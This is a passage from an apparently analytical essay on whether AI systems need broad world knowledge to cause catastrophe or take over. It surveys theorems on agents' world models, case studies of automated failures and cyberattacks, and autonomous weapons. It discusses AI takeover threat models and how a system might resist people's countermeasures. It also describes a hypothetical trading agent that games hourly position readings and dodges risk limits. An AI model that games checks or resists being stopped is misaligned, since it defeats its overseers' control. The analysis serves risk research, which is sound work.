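The extension to hidden states applies even to a blind agent, one that can't tell any state from any other and so would seem unable to understand its surroundings. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no deadline. A blind agent can therefore do as well as possible by choosing the right opening action and then moving at random, and it may achieve its goal without detecting this. It still has to know the probability to choose the opening action. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The extension is mathematically sound, but it's weak evidence that real agents must model what they can't see.

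Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reached a more cautious conclusion about hidden states by testing agents on what they observe. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't determine the underlying probabilities without further assumptions. It does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories with clearly different prospects. For fully visible environments, Nayebi assumed good average performance on a specified set of tests instead of competence at every goal. This is closer to how developers evaluate real systems, and it still requires the agent to have an approximately accurate model. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. For example, a trading agent doesn't need to distinguish a regulator from a broken cable if the difference never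 affects its results.

### Changed environments and causal models

An agent may have to cope with changes in the environment as well as new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already covered this case. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good decisions, without retraining, after any of a large set of changes to the variables around it, when it knows what has changed. A causal model represents what influences what and how strongly. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To keep judging the patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases are related to symptoms. The proof again relies on switching points. Richens and Everitt vary the proportions in a mixture of different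 changes to find the point at which the agent's best decision switches.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the price of a share and the number of shares traded tend to rise together. A transition table can predict both without showing whether one causes the other, and Richens and colleagues note that such a table is enough for an agent to be optimal at every goal in that environment. If an exchange limited how many shares people could trade, the agent would need to know the causal relationship to predict the price.

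Of these results, the one from 2024 best supports the view that a takeover requires broad knowledge. Human opponents would keep changing an AI system's environment, for example by cutting off its power or closing its accounts, and a system that could cope with anything they might do would need a causal model of those changes. But the theorem applies only to systems that make good decisions after every change in a very large set, while a takeover has to survive only the measures people actually try. It also excludes decisions that affect the environment, such as actions by the AI that provoke human resistance, though Richens and Everitt expect that others could extend the proof to these. The theorem also doesn't cover the many trained agents that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

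The *good regulator theorem* is a much older result about regulators, which are things that keep a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. According to Richens and colleagues, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby showed in 1970 that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state. A heater that is always on would qualify if it happened to keep the room at the right temperature, though it contains no useful model of the room. On this reading, the theorem does not prove that anything able to control a system must understand it, although people sometimes cite it as proof and the paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

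Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Their repaired version covers all good regulators, but it shows only that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, and those beliefs may be trivial. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also notes criticism of the 1970 paper's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

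### How much of the world an agent must model

The "world" in these theorems is only the environment in which the agent is competent. The delivery robot could satisfy Theorem 1 with a table of states that covered only the warehouse. The theorem would apply to the whole Earth only if the agent were competent at deep goals everywhere on it.

An agent's model can have gaps even within its own environment. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied agents that never act at random and look only at the current state. They proved that if such an agent is imperfect, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 100% on some goals once the goals are deep enough. They instead check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. Good performance on those goals certifies only that part of the model. An agent that buys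 things online has to know what happens when it logs in and submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, similarly proved that an agent able to bring about a given set of results must have a partial model covering those results. A robot arm's partial model might cover picking up a block within reach and leave out most other things.

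These results imply that a system that is superhuman at breaking into computers must have an accurate model of the parts of networks that its attacks depend on. Its success would not be evidence that it models the people who own the computers.

Theorem 1 also requires an agent that can take on many different goals, but many narrow systems have only one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much the optimal behaviour for a single goal reveals about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that depends only on the current state is a list of 20 choices, and there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) such lists. If all environments are equally likely to begin with, each list is optimal in an equal share of them, so learning which list is optimal provides exactly 20 × log₂ 5 bits of information,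 or about 46 bits. The environment's transition table contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so this is about a fortieth of a bit per probability.

That is far too little to reconstruct the table. A particular agent might know much more, especially if it plans with a model, but its skill at the one goal doesn't require it to. The trading agent, which only maximises profit, is closer to this case than to the agent in Theorem 1. An observer couldn't use the betting method on it, because it doesn't accept new goals. This matters for the dispute over narrow systems because an agent may be excellent at one goal without the detailed model that competence at many goals requires.

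No theorem establishes how much of the real world an agent would have to model to take it over, and the existing theorems are hard to adapt to this question. Under Theorem 1's definitions, "eventually be in control of the world" is a single sub-goal, so it has depth one. Theorem 1 gives no useful limit at that depth, and Theorem 2 covers only immediate goals. A real takeover would have many stages, but an agent might be able to complete one particular series of stages without being able to achieve every goal of that depth.

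The assumptions of Theorem 1 are also a poor fit for catastrophes. The theorem requires that the agent can always return to any earlier state, but human extinction and permanent loss of control are by definition irreversible, so an agent could not make 25 attempts at a transition that ends in extinction. The transition probabilities must also stay the same, but people learn from attacks and change their defences. Including everything people know in the description of the state could solve this second problem, but it would require an enormous number of states.

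These results still support a reasonable informal argument that a takeover needs broad knowledge. Each countermeasure gives the system a new problem, such as replacing a power supply, recovering frozen money or finding people who will still cooperate. A system that could solve all of them would be close to the general agent in Theorem 1 and would need a similarly broad model of the world. The argument's strength depends on how many such problems people could create before the damage was done.

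## Accidents and attacks in markets, networks and infrastructure

Six incidents help to test whether an automated system needs world knowledge to cause large-scale harm. They are the North American blackout of 2003, the Flash Crash in US markets in 2010, the trading losses of Knight Capital in 2012, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025. Investigators have worked out, often to the second, how long the systems involved did damage before anyone stopped them.

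The programs and devices at fault in the six cases were ordinary software and electronics that followed rules people had written, and investigators did not blame any of the cases on a learning system. Most of these systems had less agency than the trading agent described earlier. The cases can show how much harm is possible with almost no world knowledge, and how fast people respond. But because these systems had no goals to protect, the cases can't show what an AI agent would do when people tried to stop it. They also reveal little about how often automation fails, since small failures rarely get long public reports.

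### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official inquiry by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long the sale took (quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, *The Flash Crash*).

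Under this rule, the program's own sales could raise trading volume, which would make it sell faster. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If anxious traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 80,000 a minute, it would try to sell 7,200, even though no more people wanted to own them. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level. Much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Sixteen such accounts made almost a third of the day's trades in the contract, but together they rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

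In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1%. By then, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%. The sell program kept running until 2:51 as the price rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

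Some individual shares moved more sharply than the market as a whole. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors' standing instructions to sell if a price fell far enough. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at the best price ahead of slower traders. They think such events temporarily shake confidence but probably do little to keep markets from functioning. The programs involved set one another off without any common design, as they came from different firms and followed different rules.

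### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it mistakenly bought and sold so many shares in 45 minutes that it lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to old code on a single server.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different trading venues. Its eight servers still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote a replacement and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on seven servers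 but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, 212 small orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out more orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

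Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which left Power Peg active on all eight and increased the number of bad orders.

### Risk limits, halts and kill switches

A *pre-trade risk limit* is an automatic check on an order before it reaches an exchange. The software adds the order to the firm's existing positions and unfilled orders, and rejects it if the total would exceed a fixed amount. Other checks reject orders that are unusually large, far from the market price or apparently duplicated. The SEC adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring such controls, and it was in force when Knight's router failed.

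Knight had no working limit on the positions its router built up, so its losses aren't evidence that such limits fail. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. A working $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once. It might also have interrupted legitimate trading on other days, and the right limit is much easier to choose in hindsight. The SEC (2013) made Knight pay $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, a small sum compared with the loss.

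Checking every order would also defeat the trading agent's earlier trick of selling its shares before each hourly reading and buying them back afterwards. The agent could still learn to stay just under the limit, or to spread its positions across several brokers if its owner had given it accounts with them.

A *trading halt*, or circuit breaker, stops all trading in a share, a contract or a whole market for a set time. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend brief halts, followed by an auction that collects orders before trading resumes, so that traders don't race each other to get out. Their main example is the five-second pause in the Flash Crash. That single recovery is limited evidence, because buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also did not protect individual shares.

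Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell because they feared being locked in, although prices might have fallen sharply without the rule.

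A *kill switch* disconnects a trading system or cancels all its outstanding orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit. It had none for the router, and no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. A manual switch works only after someone decides to use it, and each minute of indecision cost Knight about $10 million.

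### Warnings about AI traders acting alike

These safeguards mostly protect one firm or one market at a time. Central banks also worry that AI systems at many firms could make the same mistake at once. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data might take increasingly similar positions. If they all sold in a crisis, they would make it worse. The committee also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

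A model could learn this without world knowledge if trades that made prices jump had tended to bring large profits in training. In the same way, the trading agent could learn to avoid halts that it didn't represent.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the major economies, listed correlated trading among the risks of AI in a November 2024 report. Its follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), examined how authorities could detect such risks and found that their monitoring was still at an early stage. It also highlighted financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers.

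Both bodies were describing possibilities rather than incidents that had happened. Similar systems can destabilise a market if they respond to a fall by selling, but they would halt the fall if they all treated low prices as a bargain. The Flash Crash is a partial precedent, but it came from unrelated programs, so a rule requiring every firm to use a different model would not have prevented it.

### The 2003 blackout

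On 14 August 2003, an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the blackout to poor planning, overgrown trees and failed monitoring at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and to weak support from the organisations that oversaw the regional grid.

The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing warned the operators that it had. Its server failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who didn't tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but the alarms still weren't working. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was operating normally and discounted outside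 phone calls about failed lines.

Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. The company had no automatic system for this and didn't try to do it by hand. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line shut down, and the failure began to spread beyond the company's control.

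Protective relays spread the failure further. To detect short circuits, the common type of relay divides a power line's voltage *V* by its current *I* to get the line's apparent impedance, *Z* = *V*/*I*. It disconnects the line if *Z* stays too low for a set time. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, but so does a severe overload. If the voltage fell by 10% and the current doubled, *Z* would drop to 45% of its normal value. Relays in Ohio and Michigan disconnected undamaged lines one after another, and each disconnection overloaded the next line.

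The cascade took about seven minutes and shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. According to the task force, people can't stop such a cascade once it starts. The disconnections eventually contained it by separating the failing region from the rest of the eastern grid, which kept running. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

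A relay is a clear example of a reactive agent with no model of its surroundings. The relays needed better settings and coordination rather than removal, because they protect expensive equipment from damage, which makes recovery faster.

### NotPetya

NotPetya was a deliberate attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, alleges that they and others planned it to disable computers in Ukraine. The indictment describes the attack in detail, but its claims are accusations, not court findings.

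The attackers chose M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program that companies used to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. From April 2017 they altered its software updates to learn which organisations had installed them. On 27 June, the eve of a Ukrainian public holiday, they redirected update requests to a server in France, which delivered the malware from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time.

After that, the malware needed no instructions to spread. It checked an infected computer for antivirus programs, searched the network for other machines and tried to steal passwords that would let it into them. If its usual methods of running on those machines failed, it tried two known Windows exploits. It then encrypted files and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers had no way to recover the files even if the victim paid.

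About two hours after the delivery began, the malware reached Heritage Valley, a two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another infected organisation. It then spread between the health system's computers using stolen passwords. Staff lost access to patient records and had to repeat laboratory tests before operations. Heritage Valley went without critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, and without some administrative systems for almost a month.

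The delivery company FedEx spent about $400 million on response and recovery, and a large American drug manufacturer spent over $500 million. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* gives an alleged total of $10 billion. The malware resembled a cruder form of the narrow virus that Turchin and Denkenberger imagined. People chose the target, the route and the date, and the malware used rules to find and enter computers, with no way to distinguish a Ukrainian bank from an American hospital.

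### CrowdStrike and AWS

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the July 2024 crashes to a file of fixed rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike keeps this file separate from the software's AI models for detecting attacks, which were not at fault.

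On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that crashed computers running its software. The rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them, so it tried to read past the end of the list. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests missed the mismatch because earlier rules of the same type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to read a 21st value.

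CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. It still affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft's count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It seriously disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't revive those that had crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online. The company had tested new versions of its main software on small groups of customers first, but not files of this kind. It now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to accept them.

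The AWS outage began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other. AWS rents computing services to other companies, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how one program continually writes plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB's machines, while three copies of a second program apply them by updating an address record. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the address record in northern Virginia empty.

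The deletion also left the system in a state that stopped all three copies from making repairs. Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record after about two and a half hours, but by then other automated systems had fallen behind. The program that manages AWS's servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them. Another system then removed healthy machines from service because their network connections weren't ready, and engineers had to switch off its automatic responses. Most services were back to normal after fourteen and a half hours. Many internet services outside AWS also went down, and Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that owners of internet-connected mattresses lost sleep.

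### What set the size of the harm

| Incident | Reach | Identical copies | Speed | Time to human intervention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Power grid in eight US states and Ontario | Many relays of a common type | Cascade over in 7 minutes | No effective action before or during the cascade | 4 days in parts of the US, over a week in Ontario |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | US futures and share markets | One sell program, among many different traders | Lowest point of the E-mini in 13 minutes | Automatic pause came first | 23 minutes for the E-mini |
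| Knight Capital, 2012 | US share markets, through one broker | 1 server, later 8 | About 1,500 trades a second | 45 minutes to stop the orders | Loss of over $460 million was permanent |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Networks connected to users of a Ukrainian program | One on each infected computer | Reached a US hospital system in about 2 hours | Varied by victim | A week to a month at Heritage Valley |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Core of the Windows operating system | About 8.5 million | All within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors in ten days |
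| AWS, 2025 | Address of a widely used database | 3 | Immediate | 50 minutes to find the cause | About 14.5 hours for most services |

All six systems had almost no world knowledge, so differences in knowledge can't explain why some did far more damage than others. The comparison supports the claim that systems can cause large harm without such knowledge, at least up to several billion dollars. It can't show how much more harm a knowledgeable system with the same reach would have done.

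A failure's speed and the number of faulty copies don't by themselves determine how severe it is. The Flash Crash and the cascade in the blackout were about equally fast, yet the market recovered in minutes and the grid took days. Prices can rise again as soon as buyers return, but operators have to restart power plants and reconnect lines in a careful order. CrowdStrike's faulty file was on millions of machines, while a single empty record was enough to disrupt AWS because so many services depended on it.

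Quick intervention helps only if it also reverses the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in just over an hour, but recovery took more than a hundred times as long. Reach explains more than the other factors in the table, if reach includes what depends on the affected machines and how hard they are to repair.

The U.S. Department of Justice attributes two attacks on Ukraine's power grid to the same Russian unit. In December 2015, after months of preparation, attackers took remote control of substations at three power companies and cut off more than 225,000 customers. A year later, they used malware built specifically to operate substation switches and interrupted the power supply to Kyiv for about an hour. The 2003 blackout, which nobody planned, affected an area with about 50 million people. Expertise and intent evidently didn't determine the size of these events, although the grids differed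 and the attackers may not have wanted a larger blackout.

In several of the accidents, more knowledge within the system's own domain would have reduced the harm. The fund's program did not account for the price at which it was selling, Knight's router had no information that its orders were complete, and the relays could not distinguish an overload from a short circuit. These failures are evidence against the idea that limited knowledge makes a system safe.

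NotPetya reached so many companies because its makers knew which program Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes and had spent months inside that program's update system. As in the earlier example of the intelligence officers, people supplied the knowledge the malware lacked. These incidents are not evidence that a system could gain such reach alone without understanding how to get it.

### Systems that did not resist

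None of the six systems adapted to the people trying to stop it. The relays did not interfere when engineers reconnected the lines, and no second faulty file appeared after CrowdStrike withdrew the first. Knight's router kept trading after an attempted repair only because the repair was a mistake. At AWS, engineers could work cautiously on a server failure for which they had no established recovery procedure. Caution would have been much riskier against an opponent that responded to each step.

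Of these cases, NotPetya came closest to resisting attempts to stop it. It checked for antivirus programs, had fallback methods, and deleted records that investigators might have used. Its makers had written each of these responses in advance, and it couldn't generate new ones when a victim did something they hadn't foreseen. This fits Carlsmith's view that the harm done by systems that don't seek power is limited by the power they already have.

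The damage was also far below that of a global catastrophe. The blackout exceeded the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, as did NotPetya if the alleged total is right. But even $10 billion is only about an hour of the world's economic output in 2017. On the scale used here, all six were serious but local harms, although NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure were local only in severity, not in geographic reach.

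Part of the reason is that all six systems acted on things that people could repair, replace or do without for a while. A system connected to weapons could do irreversible harm, and halting it after 45 minutes might be too late.

Recovery also depended on systems that had not failed. Most of the eastern grid stayed on in 2003, CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and AWS customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. A failure that hit every region and every type of machine at once would leave much less to rebuild from, so scaling up the harm from these incidents in proportion to the number of systems involved could badly underestimate the harm it would do.

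## Autonomous functions in weapons and nuclear warning systems

Militaries already let software carry out parts of an attack, and the software needs no more knowledge about the world than a trading program does. Whether it could cause a global catastrophe depends largely on which weapons people connect it to and how much time they have to stop it.

### What a weapon needs to find and strike a target

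US military policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a system must sense its surroundings, classify what it senses, track the target and guide itself to it.

*Sensing* turns the surroundings into numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image. *Classification* uses those numbers to sort objects into categories. A neural network trained on labelled pictures might score part of an image 0.90 for "tank" and 0.05 for "tractor", and the weapon treats the object as a target if the "tank" score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer tanks but striking more tractors. *Tracking* connects sightings over time. If an object moved ten metres north in the last second, the software looks for it about ten metres further north in the next. *Guidance* keeps correcting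 the weapon's course toward the target's expected position.

Tracking and guidance use a world model, but it only has to cover how a few objects move over a few seconds. A weapon can hit a tank without representing who is inside, which country they serve or whether the war has ended. It can also kill soldiers without distinguishing those who are still fighting from those trying to surrender. The two can look alike, which makes obeying the laws of war much harder than hitting a target.

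Some weapons had autonomous functions long before modern AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) mentions Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound, and a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator. According to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Tomahawk cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground since the 1980s.

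Neural networks have made it much easier to recognise objects in ordinary video. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, lists terminal guidance, image recognition and homing among the predictable tasks that need little processing power or memory. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets. Retraining these models takes few resources, and it has to be done often because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

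### Drones in Ukraine

Drones of all kinds account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). People steer many of these drones by radio while watching live video, and jamming can break the connection on the final approach. With autonomous terminal guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen and the software flies the last stretch. CSIS reports that the software can lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions.

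CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs an average of five to ten drones per hit at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. This fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results. A strike can also count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

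Few drones had this software at the time. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about half a percent of that production. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack. Even in the first attack without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people remotely steered dozens of ground robots and drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that no deployed AI application handled the whole process from identifying a target to striking it.

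Reports from 2026 suggest that some Russian drones have gone further, with software choosing the final target. On 6 July a small winged drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and outside specialists said that operators had directed the aircraft towards a specific place. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that investigators who examined this wreck and several others believe software chose the final target.

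The headline of Meduza's *NYT* (2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", which is misleading if people decided where to send it. It is also unclear how common such drones are. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) described widespread use of the same family of drones, but the later reports still called the targeting system experimental.

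Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv did so. Kryzhanivska cites a Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent at the city in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the attacks to improve its guidance software, partly by studying videos that residents post. If so, people are supplying the broad knowledge of the world that the drones lack, as NotPetya's makers did for their malware.

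Autonomous guidance also makes a weapon harder to stop. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that jamming can't redirect these Russian drones, and that ones knocked off course now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). A weapon that no longer depends on a radio link can keep flying when defenders jam that link, without understanding that they are trying to stop it.

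### Swarms

In a true swarm, drones exchange information, divide the work and adjust when some are lost. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with such swarms in Ukraine. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. People set the target, and the drones coordinated the attack among themselves.

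A large number of drones isn't necessarily a swarm. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian long-range drones that carry cameras and form a mesh network, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. Such a network can keep a distant pilot in contact with a drone, so it may extend human control rather than replace it. Demonstrations have involved far more aircraft than Swarmer's operations. Maas and colleagues mention 103 small US drones that flew in formation and regrouped, but holding a formation is much easier than choosing targets under fire.

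| Weapon or operation | What people did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack near Lyptsi, 2024 | Steered the robots and drones remotely | No reported choice of targets |
| Drones with terminal guidance | Chose the target | Flew the final approach |
| Swarmer's small groups, 2025 | Set the target | Coordinated the drones |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Sent it towards a specific place | Chose the final target, according to investigators |

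### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by features such as speed, height and direction. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. It appeared to the battery's crew to be heading straight for them. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no valid reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

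The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment to link it to its headquarters, so the crew couldn't easily compare what they saw with a wider picture of the air traffic.

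On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in his book *Army of None* that the crew was ordered to make its launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode. The crew didn't intend to fire, but the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Patriot was generally reliable at its main task. A US Defense Science Board task force found that it had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had probably destroyed them all. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with as many as 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The task force also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust it.

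A person approved the launch against the Tornado, but had little time and relied on the same radar classification that had caused the error. Human approval is a much stronger safeguard when the approver has an independent source of information.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon after reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

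Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles, since the Soviet Union could retaliate with thousands of warheads. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and their software had misidentified it as the glare of rocket engines.

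Petrov's reasoning relied on knowledge of the world that the warning system lacked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack happens on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an officer who heard the alarm should put the chance of an attack at about 1%. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles or fewer, while every false alarm reported that few, the chance after such a report would fall to about one in 10,000. Nobody could work out these figures from the satellite's images alone, because they depend on what governments want and how they would fight.

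Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning that radar didn't support, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. The case still shows that a system that controls no weapons could affect decisions about nuclear war. If leaders had believed its report, they would have had only minutes to respond before the expected impact.

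A narrow warning system could trigger a global catastrophe, nuclear war, through a classification error. It wouldn't need to plan or gain power, because people have already built the weapons and the procedures for using them. It might fail because it had no way to judge whether an attack was plausible. This is a strong objection to treating a lack of world knowledge as a safeguard in itself. It doesn't show that a narrow system could take over, since neither the warning system nor anyone else would be in control after such a war.

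### The flash war argument

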